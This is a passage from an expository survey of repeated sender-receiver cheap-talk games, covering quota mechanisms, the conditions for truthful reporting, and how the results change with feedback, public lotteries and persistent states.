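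The receiver can get at most 2/3, which it does by ignoring part of what it knows. When it hears s₁, the report is true and playing R would give it a payoff of 1. It tosses a coin instead, because if it acted on the report, the sender would babble from then on and the receiver's payoff would drop to about 1/3. In this example, full revelation therefore leaves the receiver a third below its ideal payoff, and patience doesn't reduce that loss.

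The receiver could get 2/3 in a single meeting if the sender said only whether the state is s₀. A receiver who learned that it isn't would be indifferent between M and R and could toss the same coin. In every equilibrium of the single meeting, the two players get the same payoff. The sender cannot get more than the receiver, because the receiver plays M only if it thinks s₂ is at least as likely as s₁, and R only if it thinks s₁ is at least as likely as s₂. If the sender got less, it would gain by swapping the two reports. Repetition therefore doesn't benefit the receiver here. It adds only outcomes in which the sender does better than the receiver, with a payoff of up to 1 for the sender, because the threat of babbling can make the receiver choose the sender's favourite action after a truthful report.

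If the players could observe the state after each period, as in Kivinen and Kuzmics' model, the receiver would notice the swap the first time the sender tried it. With independent states and the same payoffs, a patient receiver could then get a payoff close to 1 by the folk theorem, although the threat that supports this outcome does not survive renegotiation.

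## Why the payoff set has exactly this shape

Renault and colleagues' characterisation rests on two theorems. Let E be the set of payoff pairs that meet C1 and C2, the conditions on the sender's honesty and on the receiver's babbling payoff. Theorem 1 shows that patient players can get arbitrarily close to every payoff pair in E. Theorem 2 shows the converse, that no equilibrium has payoffs outside E, under a restriction on how the state moves. Theorem 2 holds for Nash equilibria, which place no demands on play after unexpected moves, so it also holds for every stricter kind of equilibrium.

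### Blocks, quotas and made-up reports

The proof of Theorem 1 constructs an equilibrium for each payoff pair in E. It starts from a stationary rule y that produces the pair when the sender is truthful. The players again divide time into blocks, here of N periods. Within each block, each state has a quota of reports as close as possible to its long-run share. If 75% of quarters are good and a block has ten quarters, the quotas might be eight good reports and two bad ones.

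The receiver responds to each report with the action or lottery that y prescribes, until the sender makes a report that exceeds its quota. From that period to the end of the block, the receiver ignores the sender and acts on made-up reports that fill every quota exactly. At the start of the next block, the report counts reset to zero and the receiver listens to the sender again.

The sender must be able to check that the receiver is following this plan, so the made-up reports follow from the earlier ones by a formula that both players know. If y calls for a lottery, the players use the public lottery to carry it out, so the sender can tell an unlucky draw from disobedience. If the receiver ever takes the wrong action, both babble forever.

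### Why the sender tells the truth in most periods

The sender's actions in one block don't affect the quotas in the next, so the sender can treat each block as a separate problem. As in the two-state example, it plays a best reply to the quotas. Renault and colleagues have to show that any such reply is truthful in most periods.

By the law of large numbers, the frequencies of the states in a long block are probably close to their long-run values. An honest sender therefore rarely exhausts a quota until near the end, so its average payoff is close to U¹(μ₀, y), the payoff from truthful reporting. The sender's best strategy must earn at least as much as honest reporting.

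Whatever strategy the sender uses, the reports in a block, counting both real and made-up ones, match the quotas, and the states have their usual frequencies on average. The joint distribution μ of states and reports is therefore a copula, or very nearly one, and C1 ensures that no copula gives the sender a higher payoff than truth-telling does.

This is not quite enough, because some very different copula might pay the sender just as much as the truth. Renault and colleagues close the gap with a lemma. If every copula other than the truth pays the sender strictly less, then for some κ > 0

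U¹(μ₀, y) − U¹(μ, y) ≥ κ‖μ − μ₀‖ for every copula μ,

where ‖μ − μ₀‖ adds up the absolute differences between the entries of the two tables. A misreport costs the sender at least in proportion to its size.

The set of copulas is a polyhedron with finitely many corners, one of which is the truth. Any copula is a weighted average of these corners. Let w be the total weight on corners other than the truth. Each of those corners lowers the sender's payoff by at least some fixed amount c₁, so the copula lowers it by at least wc₁. The copula also lies within wc₂ of the truth, where c₂ is the distance from the truth to the farthest corner. The sender's loss is therefore at least κ = c₁/c₂ times the copula's distance from the truth.

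In the two-state example with c = 1.5 and equally likely states, a sender who reports L as R in a share x of all periods must report R as L equally often. It gains 0.5 from each lie of the first kind and loses 1 from each of the second, so its average payoff falls by 0.5x, which is 0.25 times the total share of lies, 2x. In a block of 1,000 periods, an honest sender earns about 0.003 less than the ideal 1.75, because chance runs exhaust a quota early. A sender who weighs all periods equally can therefore let the receiver's action mismatch the state in at most about 1.3% of them. In a block of 100 periods, the limit is 4%.

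Some rules in E satisfy C1 only with equality. For these, Renault and colleagues have the receiver follow, with a small probability, another rule that satisfies both conditions strictly. This shifts the payoffs slightly but gives the sender a strict incentive to be truthful. This step is why Theorem 1 assumes that a strict rule exists.

Both theorems still hold if the sender learns future states in advance, even the whole sequence at the start. A sender with foresight can plan its lies better, but they still have to fit the quotas.

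### Why the receiver obeys

The receiver may dislike what the plan asks of it, but if it refuses, it learns nothing beyond what it already knows.

Knowledge of the current state soon loses its value. Suppose a good quarter follows a good one with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.3, as in the earlier market example, and good quarters correspond to L in the two-state payoffs. Babbling gives the receiver 1.25 per period. A receiver who knows that the current state is L and then hears nothing more expects 1.25 + 0.75 × 0.6ᵏ from playing l in the period k steps ahead. Summed over the current and all later periods, the gain over babbling is 1.875. Acting on truthful reports gives 1.75 per period, or 0.5 more than babbling, so four periods of continued advice are worth more than knowing the current state.

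At the end of a block, the receiver can lose more than that by obeying, but the loss is bounded. In the example, no prescribed action is more than 2 worse than the best one, so obeying throughout a block of 1,000 periods loses at most 2,000 in undiscounted units. With δ = 0.9999, the advice in all later blocks is worth about 4,000 in the same units. As δ approaches one, the value of later advice grows without limit, while the loss from finishing the block does not. The later advice has positive value because C2 holds with strict inequality.

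The threat to babble is credible for the same reason as in the fixed-state game, and Kivinen and Kuzmics's objection to it also applies here.

### Why the block length comes first

The proof first fixes a block length N large enough for the law of large numbers to apply, then raises the discount factor δ above a threshold that depends on N. The construction fails if N grows while δ stays fixed.

In the two-state example with equally likely states and c = 1.5, a sender that reports R in every period does worse than an honest one if it weighs both halves of a block equally. But it does better if a period in the second half counts for less than half as much as the corresponding period in the first. This happens when δ is below about 0.9986 for blocks of 1,000 periods, and below about 0.99986 for blocks of 10,000. Subtler lies remain profitable at even higher discount factors. A very long block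 therefore encourages an impatient sender to use up its favourable reports early and accept losses later.

The discount factor also has to be high because the players are patient, not because they meet often. If the adviser and client met daily instead of quarterly, the discount factor per meeting would rise, but the market would also change less between meetings. The client's knowledge would then remain useful for more meetings after a refusal, and a block would need more meetings to contain a representative sample of states. Renault and colleagues point out that the theorems do not cover the limit in which meetings become more and more frequent.

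### A false history that no test can detect

For Theorem 2, take any Nash equilibrium, however complicated, at any discount factor. The sender may never tell the truth in it, and the receiver may run elaborate checks on the reports. Renault and colleagues summarise it by a single stationary rule. For each state s and action b, they define

y(b | s) = (1/m(s)) · E[Σₙ (1 − δ)δⁿ⁻¹ · 1{sₙ = s, bₙ = b}],

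where sₙ and bₙ are the state and action in period n, and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when both match and 0 otherwise. This is the discounted share of the time spent in state s during which the receiver plays b. A truthful sender facing a receiver who followed y would produce exactly the equilibrium payoffs, so these are U(μ₀, y). It remains to check that y satisfies the two conditions.

C2 holds because the receiver could ignore every message and play its best uninformed action. The state has distribution m in each period, so this would earn the receiver its babbling payoff.

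For C1, suppose that some copula μ paid the sender more than the truth does against y. Renault and colleagues show how the sender could profit from it. In each period, it invents a false state tₙ and sends the message it would have sent in equilibrium if all the false states so far had been real. They construct the false states so that four properties hold:

- The sender can invent them as it goes along. Given the current true state, the false states up to now are independent of future true states.
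- The false sequence follows exactly the same probability law as the true one.
- In every period, the true and false states have joint distribution μ.
- Given all the false states so far, the probabilities of the current true state depend only on the current false one, and are μ(· | tₙ).

Because of the second property, the receiver cannot detect the deception by any statistical test, whether it counts single reports, pairs or longer runs. It reacts to the false states exactly as it would have reacted to true ones, so the discounted share of periods with false state t and action b is m(t)y(b | t). The last property then gives the distribution of the true state behind each such pair. Without it, the receiver's actions might depend on earlier false states that carried extra information about the present, and the payoff would not reduce to a formula in μ and y. With it, the sender's payoff from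 the deception is

Σ m(t) μ(s | t) y(b | t) u¹(s, b) = U¹(μ, y),

where the sum runs over all s, t and b. The sender cannot gain by deviating from an equilibrium, so U¹(μ₀, y) ≥ U¹(μ, y). The argument works for every copula, and that is C1.

In the market example, suppose again that the adviser calls every bad quarter good and a third of the good quarters bad. If it picks those good quarters at random, a client who compares successive reports will catch it, because a bad report would follow another only 30% of the time, while bad quarters follow bad ones 70% of the time.

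The adviser can avoid this by taking its last report into account. In a good quarter, it reports "bad" with probability 7/9 if its last report was bad and 1/7 if its last report was good. In a bad quarter, it always reports "good". Every bad report is therefore false, so the quarter after one is good with probability 0.9, and the adviser reports "bad" again with probability 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7. After a good report, the next quarter is good with probability 0.7, and the adviser switches to "bad" with probability 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1. The reports therefore have the same transition probabilities as the market.

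In general, if the last false state was t′ and the true state is now s, the sender draws t with probability proportional to μ(s, t)p(t | t′)/m(t), where p(t | t′) is the probability of moving from t′ to t.

### Which kinds of change the argument covers

This recipe does not work for every Markov chain. The sender can predict the next true state from the current false one in two ways. It can infer the current true state and move that forward one step, or it can move the false state forward one step and infer the true state from the result. The false sequence stays in step with the true one only if the two predictions match.

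They always match under what Renault and colleagues call Assumption A. It requires a number α(s′) ≥ 0 for each state such that

p(s′ | s) = α(s′) whenever s′ ≠ s.

The probability α(s) of entering state s must be the same from every other state. The α's must also add up to at most 1 when any one of them is left out, because otherwise some state would have a negative probability of staying put. If C is the sum of all the α's, both predictions equal α(s) + (1 − C)μ(s | t) for every copula.

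Assumption A holds in several familiar cases:

- Successive states are independent.
- There are only two states.
- The state stays the same until a random shock arrives, after which nature draws a new state from the invariant distribution. Shocks arrive with the same probability π in every period, so α(s) = πm(s).
- There are three states, and in every period the state moves to one of the other two with equal probability, as in the earlier three-state example.

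The two-state market with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 is a shock process with π = 0.4. A good quarter stays good with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9.

Under Assumption A, the payoffs that patient players can reach depend on the invariant distribution, not on the state's persistence. Two markets with π = 0.4 and π = 0.01 have the same limit set if they have the same long-run frequencies. Players in the second market need far more patience, because a typical spell between shocks lasts 100 periods and a block has to contain many spells. When π = 0, the state never changes and the result no longer applies. The limit set is then typically different, so it jumps at π = 0, even though a tiny π has little effect at any given discount factor.

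### A cycle of five states

Renault and colleagues also give an example where Assumption A fails and players can do better than E allows. Five states, 0 to 4, lie on a circle, and in each period the state moves to one of its two neighbours with equal probability. State 0 can follow 1 or 4 but not 2 or 3, so the chance of entering it depends on the previous state.

The receiver chooses a number from 0 to 4. Both players get 1 if it matches the state. Otherwise both get 0, except that the sender gets c > 1 if the receiver plays 1 in state 0 or 0 in state 1.

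The payoff pair (1, 1) requires the receiver to match the state in every period. It lies outside E because the sender would gain by swapping its reports of 0 and 1. Summed over the five states, the sender earns 5 by reporting honestly and 3 + 2c by swapping. If c = 1.25 and the receiver checked only the frequencies of reports, the sender would swap and average 1.1, while the receiver would average 0.6.

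But a swap can be detected from the order of the reports. Swapping 0 and 1 turns the true sequence 4, 0, 1, 2 into 4, 1, 0, 2, and the state can never jump from 4 to 1. Suppose the receiver follows each report as long as it is a neighbour of the previous one, and otherwise babbles forever, for instance by always playing 4. Babbling gives each player an average payoff of 1/5.

Suppose the sender reports 1 when the state is 0, which immediately gains it c − 1. With probability 1/2 the state then moves to 1, and the sender can report 0 and collect c again. With probability 1/2 the state moves to 4, where the only reports that avoid babbling are 0 and 2, and either gives the sender 0 instead of 1. The same odds apply if the sender is in state 1 and has reported 0. So every period in which the sender collects c is followed, half the time, by a period in which it loses 1. If c − 1 is less than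 1/2, a patient sender does better by being honest. Players can therefore sustain (1, 1) for any c between 1 and 3/2, even though (1, 1) fails C1.

If c is above 2, no statistical test can keep the sender truthful. The sender could report every state's mirror image, exchanging 0 with 1 and 2 with 4 and leaving 3 as it is. Neighbours remain neighbours under this exchange, so the false sequence has exactly the same law as the true one. It earns the sender 2c + 1 across the five states, more than the 5 from truthful reports. Renault and colleagues' argument shows that, for every chain, with or without Assumption A, the sender cannot gain from an undetectable copula of this kind in equilibrium. The payoff (1, 1) is therefore out of reach. Under Assumption A every copula is undetectable, so the receiver has no use for any test beyond counting.

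### Quotas in the theory of linked decisions

The idea of rationing claims predates its use in cheap talk. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, studied groups that face many independent copies of the same decision and whose members have private preferences. They trace the approach to Townsend (1982), who considered an insurance arrangement that limits how many times one party may claim a bad year.

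One of their examples is a vote between two people on options a and b. Each person prefers one option, either strongly or mildly, and all four possibilities are equally likely. When the two disagree, the stronger preference ought to win, but in a single vote everyone would claim to feel strongly. If the two face many such votes, the rules can require each person to claim a strong preference in exactly half of them. Anyone who exaggerates in one vote must then understate their preference in another that matters more, so each person does best to claim a strong preference where they have one.

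Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of linked problems K grows, this kind of mechanism comes arbitrarily close to any ex ante efficient rule. A rule is ex ante efficient if, before anyone knows their preferences, no alternative would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The share of problems in which the quotas force someone to lie falls roughly in proportion to 1/√K. The two-state example follows the same pattern, with a quota running out when 8% of a 100-period block is left and when 2.5% of a 1,000-period block is left. When decisions are made in sequence, Jackson and Sonnenschein also fix K first and then require a discount factor close to one.

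Because the rule is efficient, Jackson and Sonnenschein's agents have no reason to shuffle their reports. If an agent gained by reporting one set of preferences as another, the designer could have built the shuffle into the rule. That would help the agent and leave everybody else as well off as before, because nobody else's payoff depends on this agent's true preferences. In a sender-receiver game, the receiver's payoff does depend on the sender's private information. The receiver's ideal outcome in the three-state example is efficient, but the sender would gain by swapping s₁ and s₂, and the receiver would be worse off. So Renault and colleagues need C1 as a separate condition. They also need C2, because Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism makes the decisions itself, whereas a receiver without commitment must want to keep to the quotas.

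With more than two types, an agent may lie more often than the quotas force it to, contrary to what Jackson and Sonnenschein originally stated. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, give a counterexample with three types, A, B and C, and three problems, in which an agent must report each type once. An agent whose true types are A, A and B has to lie at least once, for instance by reporting A, C, B. But if being taken for C when it is really A would hurt it badly, it prefers to report A, B, C and lie twice. They also show that with n types an agent may lie up to n − 1 times as often as necessary. The share of lies still goes to zero as K grows, so the theorem holds. Renault and colleagues' proof avoids this problem because it limits lies by how much they reduce the sender's payoff, not by how many the quotas force.

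Quotas also depend on knowing the right frequencies. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, measure the effect of errors in the designer's estimate of the distribution. They also bound the errors in the final decisions when the number of linked problems is finite, and prove that no mechanism without payments can guarantee a tighter bound. In *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026), a principal who delegates several decisions without knowing the joint distribution of the states gains nothing from linking them. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) finds that a quota rule minimizes worst-case regret for a receiver who can commit.

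### When more than one player has private information

Escobar and Toikka (2013) studied a similar problem in *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information*, at the same time as Renault and colleagues but independently. In their games, several players each observe a private state that follows its own Markov chain, send messages and then act. Plain quotas are not enough in these games, because a player's past reports help the others predict their next report.

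They illustrate this with two colluding firms that want the lower-cost firm to make each sale, at the buyer's maximum price r. Firm 1's cost is low (L) or high (H), and firm 2's is medium (M) or very high (V), with L < M < H < V. Each firm's cost stays the same from one period to the next with probability p. If both are honest, firm 2 makes the sale only when its cost is M and firm 1's is H, which happens a quarter of the time.

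Under quotas, each firm must report each of its two costs half the time. Firm 2 can meet its quota and still cheat by reporting M exactly when firm 1 reported H in the previous period. If p is high, firm 1 probably still has a high cost, and firm 2 wins the sale in p/2 of all periods. With r = 10, M = 2, V = 4 and p = 0.9, its average profit rises from 2 to 3.15.

Escobar and Toikka therefore test transitions as well as frequencies. For every combination of last period's reports and the other players' current reports, their mechanism compares the distribution of a player's next report with the true transition probabilities. If a player fails the test, the mechanism replaces its later reports with simulated ones, much as Renault and colleagues' receiver makes up reports once a quota has run out. The test is lenient enough that an honest player almost always passes, but strict enough that a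 dishonest one cannot distort the long-run pattern. An honest player can thus secure nearly its target payoff whatever the others do. When the target is efficient, this determines everyone's payoff without having to work out how the players behave.

With this mechanism and punishments for taking the wrong action, patient players can generally get close to any efficient payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold it to by playing a fixed action. Escobar and Toikka's result has no counterpart of C1 because they assume that each player's payoff depends only on its own private state, whereas the adviser's private information also affects the client's payoff. But the client has no private information that the adviser could exploit as firm 2 exploits firm 1's, so Renault and colleagues can use plain quotas even when the state is persistent. As Escobar and Toikka observe, neither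 result implies the other.

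## What the result depends on

Renault and colleagues' characterisation assumes a rule that satisfies C1 and C2 strictly, a public lottery, a sender who sees the receiver's actions, and a state that keeps changing. If any of these fails, the payoffs that patient players can reach may be quite different.

### A receiver with nothing to gain

In this game from Renault and colleagues, the states L and R are equally likely in every period, whatever happened before. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell.

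| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| State L | 1/2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| State R | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the receiver plays l after a report of L and r after a report of R, the payoffs are (3/4, 1). C1 holds strictly, because the sender's payoffs in the two states add up to 3/2 with truthful reports and to 1 with swapped ones. But C2 holds only with equality, because the receiver can get 1 by always playing r. No rule gives the receiver more than 1, so none satisfies C2 strictly, and Theorem 1 does not apply.

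The only equilibrium payoff at any discount factor is (1, 1). The receiver can guarantee itself 1 in every period and can never get more, so it never plays l in state R. So after every history the sender has some message that makes the receiver play r for certain. The sender can also send that message in state L, which gives it 1 in every period. A quota cannot prevent this, because to enforce it the receiver would sometimes have to play l without knowing the state. It would then risk a payoff of 0, and no later advice could make up for that loss.

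A tiny change in payoffs removes the problem. If the receiver gets 1.01 instead of 1 from l in state L, the same rule gives the receiver 1.005 on average, which is strictly more than babbling. Theorem 1 then applies, and very patient players can get close to (3/4, 1.005). This change of 0.01 therefore reduces the sender's lowest payoff in the patient limit from 1 to about 3/4.

Renault and colleagues' Condition B determines when such a repair is possible. It requires a rule that satisfies C1 and C2, possibly with equality, and makes the receiver's action depend on the report. If Condition B holds, arbitrarily small changes in the payoffs can produce a game with a strict rule. If it fails, it also fails for every game with nearly the same payoffs, and under Assumption A, which restricts how the state moves, all of those games have only babbling payoffs. Condition B fails in the used-car market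 because the only rule that both sides accept is never to buy.

Renault and colleagues call this a strong dichotomy in the abstract of a 2010 version. But the dichotomy concerns neighbouring games. The game in the table satisfies Condition B, yet its own equilibria give only the babbling payoffs.

### A sender whose payoff ignores the state

C1 also fails to hold strictly for a broker who earns the same commission on a sale whatever the client's circumstances. If the broker lies without changing how often each report is sent, the client takes each action just as often, so the broker's average payoff stays the same. C1 then holds with equality for every rule.

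The earlier two-state game shows how delicate this case is. The sender gets 2 from r in either state, 1 from l in state R and c from l in state L. If the receiver plays l with probability p after a report of L and q after a report of R, C1 reduces to

(c − 1)(p − q) ≥ 0,

and C2 is still p ≥ 2q. When c is above 1, C1 requires p ≥ q, and patient players can reach a whole triangle of payoffs. When c is below 1, C1 requires p ≤ q. Together with C2 this leaves only p = q = 0, so the receiver never plays l and the players get their babbling payoffs at every discount factor. At c = 1 the sender's payoff ignores the state, C1 rules nothing out, and Theorem 1 is silent.

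In *Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders*, Margaria and Smolin (2017) prove that in this case patient players can get close to every feasible payoff that gives the receiver at least its babbling payoff, provided the receiver can benefit from information. At c = 1, these payoffs form the triangle with corners (2, 1), (1.5, 1.5) and (1.25, 1).

Margaria and Smolin make the sender's total payoff independent of what it reports. The receiver can do this because the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's actions, which both players see. Quotas would not work here because the sender would rather have its good periods early. It would use up its quota of R reports at the start of each block, whatever the states, which would make its reports uninformative.

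Play alternates between communication phases, in which the sender reports truthfully and the receiver acts on the reports, and adjustment phases, in which the receiver ignores the reports. Suppose there is no discounting, the sender's target is 1.5 per period, and a communication phase lasts 100 periods. If the sender reported R 54 times, it has earned 154, which is 4 more than the target total of 150. The receiver then plays l for 8 periods, each of which pays the sender 0.5 less than the target, so the average over the 108 periods is exactly 1.5. If the sender reported R only 46 times, the receiver plays r for 8 periods instead. If the sender reported R all 100 times, the receiver would play l for the next 100 periods.

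Every sequence of reports therefore gives the sender the same payoff, so the sender has no reason to lie. An honest sender needs about 8 periods of adjustment on average after 100 periods of communication, and about 25 after 1,000, so the receiver makes informed decisions in nearly every period when the communication phases are long. The receiver accepts the adjustment phases because the sender would otherwise babble for ever.

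The method extends to several senders. In one of Margaria and Smolin's examples, a planner decides each period which of two regions gets a resource. The resource is worth 0 or 1 to society in each region, with equal probability, and only the region's representative knows which. Both representatives always want it, so in a single meeting their reports are uninformative and the planner's average payoff is 1/2. A planner who keeps each region's long-run share fixed by occasionally ignoring the reports can average close to 3/4.

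The construction's weakness is that the sender has no positive reason to be honest. Margaria and Smolin point out that if the sender's payoff depends even slightly on the state, the sender's best reply can be far from truthful. The receiver would then also need the sender's reports to work out how much the sender had earned. At c = 0.99 the players return to babbling. An adviser whose commission is exactly the same in every state is therefore a special case. For advisers who are close to this case, how much repetition achieves depends on the direction of their small remaining preferences.

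### A lottery that both players can see

Some rules require the receiver to randomise. Renault and colleagues assume a public lottery each period after the sender's report, and one of their examples, where the two states are again independent and equally likely, shows why.

| | l | m | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| State L | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |
| State R | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The receiver would like to play m in state L and r in state R. But the sender would then swap its reports, since swapping would give it 4 in L and 0 in R instead of 0 and 2. The receiver can prevent this by playing l after two thirds of the reports of L and m after the other third. The sender's payoffs in the two states then add up to 4 whether it reports truthfully (2 + 2) or swaps (4 + 0), so C1 holds with equality. On average the sender gets 2 and the receiver gets 7/6, which is the most the receiver can get under C1.

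With a public lottery, patient players can get payoffs close to (2, 7/6). Without one, the receiver would have to toss its own coin. In state L it gets 1 from m and nothing from l, so it would be tempted to play m every time and pretend that the coin had come up that way.

A fixed schedule, such as m after every third report of L, removes the receiver's discretion but lets the sender plan around it. When the next report of L would trigger m, the sender would report R in state L and save the report of L for a period when the state is R, because it loses only 2 from m in state R, compared with 4 in state L. The lottery has to come after the report so that the sender cannot foresee the outcome, and it has to be public so that the receiver cannot lie about it.

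Renault and colleagues prove that without the lottery no equilibrium comes close to (2, 7/6). A variation on their argument shows that the receiver cannot get more than its babbling payoff of 1. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, later play cannot be better for it than the equilibrium itself, whatever happens in the first period, so later play can punish the receiver but cannot reward it. If the receiver sometimes responds to a message with l, it must be willing to play l, which gives it 0 in both states, so the message is worth nothing to it. After other messages it plays only m or r. The sender gains 4 from r instead of m in state L, but only 2 in state R, so the sender's incentives lead to r at least as often in state L as in state R, which is the opposite of what the receiver wants.

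In this game, the receiver therefore benefits from repeated advice only with the lottery. In practice the assumption is not very demanding, because the players can create a lottery themselves by naming random numbers, as in *Straight Talk*, provided they can do so simultaneously after the sender's report. Rules without randomisation, such as following every report, need no lottery.

### A sender who cannot see what the receiver does

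A financial adviser may not know whether the client followed a recommendation. Renault and colleagues call the game without this feedback the blind game, and they prove that each of its Nash equilibrium payoffs is also an equilibrium payoff when the sender sees the receiver's actions. This is because if the sender ignores those actions, making them visible gives the receiver no new reason to deviate. The sender also learns nothing useful from them, as long as the receiver randomizes independently across periods given the messages.

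The reverse is false. In the next example, the states are once more independent and equally likely.

| | l | m | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| State L | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| State R | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

If the sender sees the actions, patient players can get close to payoffs of (2, 2), with the receiver playing l in state L and m in state R. The receiver would prefer r in state R, but playing it would lose the sender's advice, and babbling gives the receiver only 3/2. In the blind game the sender never sees the actions, so the receiver plays r whenever it would have played m. With truthful reports, the payoffs are then (1, 5/2).

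Being vaguer would not help the sender in the blind game. Even if it could commit to a disclosure rule, it would get at most 1 here, because the receiver never voluntarily chooses m when it thinks R is possible. This sender therefore gains more from feedback than from commitment.

Jain shows that without feedback the sender can never get more than the commitment payoff. The sender's messages cannot respond to actions it doesn't see, so the receiver's best strategy is to choose the action that is optimal for its current belief in each period. The sender then gets no more in that period than a committed sender would get from a receiver with the same belief. These beliefs change over time but average out to the long-run frequencies of the states. Because the commitment payoff is a concave function of the belief, this variation cannot raise the sender's average payoff.

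Jain characterises the payoffs the players can reach in a *uniform equilibrium*. This requires that, for any small ε, there is a single pair of strategies from which no sufficiently patient player can gain more than ε by deviating. The characterisation uses a one-period model that lies between cheap talk and commitment. The overall frequency of each message is fixed, the receiver chooses its best action after each message, and the sender can change only which states lead to which messages. Lin and Liu's notion of credibility imposes the same restriction. When states are independent across periods, the uniform equilibrium payoffs are exactly the payoffs of this model and their averages.

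Jain illustrates this with a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one of which is good. The think tank prefers reform 2 regardless of which is good, and prefers either reform to none.

| | Reform 2 | Reform 1 | No reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform 1 is good | 2, 0 | 1, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Reform 2 is good | 2, 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |

The lawmaker adopts a reform only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. Suppose each reform is the good one half the time. The think tank's payoff from a single meeting is then at most 1, because all the messages it sends must give it the same payoff. After at least one of them, the lawmaker must think reform 2 is no more than 50% likely to be good, and the think tank then gets 1 or less.

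In the repeated game, the lawmaker can hold the think tank to recommending reform 2 in two thirds of all periods. The think tank recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and in a third of the periods in which reform 1 is good. Its recommendations of reform 2 are right exactly 75% of the time, so the lawmaker follows them. The think tank's average payoff is 5/3, equal to its commitment payoff. More generally, Jain shows that a sender whose payoff does not depend on the state can always reach its commitment payoff in this way.

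The result depends heavily on the word "approximately". Near the end of a block, the think tank may recommend reform 2 when the quota for that reform is already full. The lawmaker is then supposed to adopt reform 1, which is only 25% likely to be good, for an expected payoff of 1 instead of 3. The think tank would never know if the lawmaker adopted reform 2 instead. A lawmaker who always takes the best action would do so, and the quota would then no longer limit the think tank. The strategies pass Jain's test because this happens in so few periods that the lawmaker loses almost nothing by keeping to the quota.

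They fail the stricter test of perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Jain cites a 2022 paper by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, who apply that test to independent states without feedback and find that repetition never raises the payoff of a sender whose preferences don't depend on the state. The think tank would then get 1. So whether it gets 1 or 5/3 depends on whether the lawmaker will follow a rule that barely lowers the lawmaker's payoff but that nobody can enforce.

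Requiring only approximate optimality also changes the result in the earlier example where the receiver has nothing to gain. A receiver willing to accept a negligible loss can enforce quotas there, so (3/4, 1) is a uniform equilibrium payoff even without feedback.

If the think tank sees the lawmaker's choices, Margaria and Smolin's theorem applies without any approximation in the players' incentives. The think tank can get close to 7/4, which is more than its commitment payoff. It averages 7/4 when it reports truthfully and the lawmaker adopts reform 2 whenever it is good and half the time when it is bad. The lawmaker then averages 3, the same as under babbling. When the think tank gets slightly less than 7/4, the lawmaker does slightly better than under babbling, so the threat to babble keeps the lawmaker to the agreement.

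For states that persist, Jain has only partial results. The payoffs of the one-period model are still reachable if the chain satisfies a condition very close to Assumption A, but other payoffs may be reachable too. In one example, the state stays the same from one period to the next with probability 2/3. The sender reports it truthfully in odd periods and repeats the message in even ones, and the receiver stops listening if the two messages in a pair ever differ. The receiver's average payoff is 7/3, compared with a maximum of 2 in the one-period model. Comparing the two messages rules out some lies that would not change how often each message is sent.

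Renault and colleagues note that, for independent states, their results still hold if the sender sees only a noisy signal of the receiver's action, as long as the signal is public. They leave open the case of private signals.

### A state that never changes

Now suppose that in the two-state game with c = 1.5, nature draws the state once, with equal probabilities, and keeps it for ever, so the sender is either type L or type R throughout. Let x_L and x_R be the discounted shares of time in which the receiver plays l against each type. Type L gets 2 − 0.5x_L from its own behaviour and 2 − 0.5x_R from imitating type R, so it imitates unless x_L ≤ x_R. Type R gets 2 − x_R from its own behaviour and 2 − x_L from imitating type L, so it imitates unless x_R ≤ x_L. The two shares must therefore be equal.

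If both shares are x, the receiver gets 1 + x in state L and 1 − 2x in state R, or 1 − x/2 on average. The receiver can guarantee itself 1 by always playing r, so x must be 0. The only equilibrium payoffs are therefore the babbling payoffs, (2, 1), however patient the players are. But when the state changes over time, the same players can get close to any payoffs in the triangle found earlier.

Quotas deter lying when the state changes over time, because a sender who reports L as R must later report R as L, which is worse for the sender. If the state is fixed, a sender of type L is never in state R and so never has to tell the second lie. Each type's incentive to tell the truth must then hold separately, and one type's losses cannot deter the other.

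Margaria and Smolin give a similar example with a sender who always wants the same action. If the state is fixed and the receiver initially thinks this action is probably wrong, only the babbling payoffs are possible, even if the receiver can commit to a strategy in advance. Their folk theorem therefore relies on the changing state as much as Theorem 1 does.

The general theory of games with a fixed state is older than either result. *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Hart 1982, journal version 1985) characterises all equilibrium payoffs when one of two players knows the state, both see all actions, and each cares about its long-run average payoff. Both players' actions can affect payoffs in this theory. Advice is the special case in which the informed player's actions have no direct effect on payoffs.

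Hart records the informed player's payoff separately for each state, since a player who knows the state does not care what it would get in another. Every equilibrium is equivalent to one in which the players communicate, possibly for a long time, and then settle on a plan that reveals nothing more. If either player departs from the agreed play, the other holds the deviator to the lowest payoff it can enforce.

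Communication has two kinds of step. In one, the informed player gives a signal, which changes the other player's belief about the state. In the other, the two players hold a joint lottery, which changes what they will do but not the belief. The informed player's list of payoffs must stay the same whichever signal it gives. If a type got more after one of its signals than after another, it would always give the better one, and the other player could not detect this. The informed player can therefore reveal information only when it is indifferent about doing so. Hart calls the resulting process a *bi-martingale*, because neither the beliefs nor the payoffs drift on average and only one of them moves at a time.

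This freedom does not help a sender whose payoff ignores the state. Habu, Lipnowski and Ravid (2024), in *Knowing the informed player's payoffs and simple play in repeated games*, show that any equilibrium payoff such a player can get in a repeated game with a fixed state can also be reached in a simple equilibrium that reveals information only in an initial phase. After that phase of an advice game, the receiver learns nothing more and chooses the best action for its belief. The sender therefore gets what it could have got in a single meeting, which is 1 for the think tank. Corrao and Dai (2026), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, note that extra rounds of talk before a single decision do not raise the best payoff of such a sender either.

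### Why quadratic losses allow full revelation

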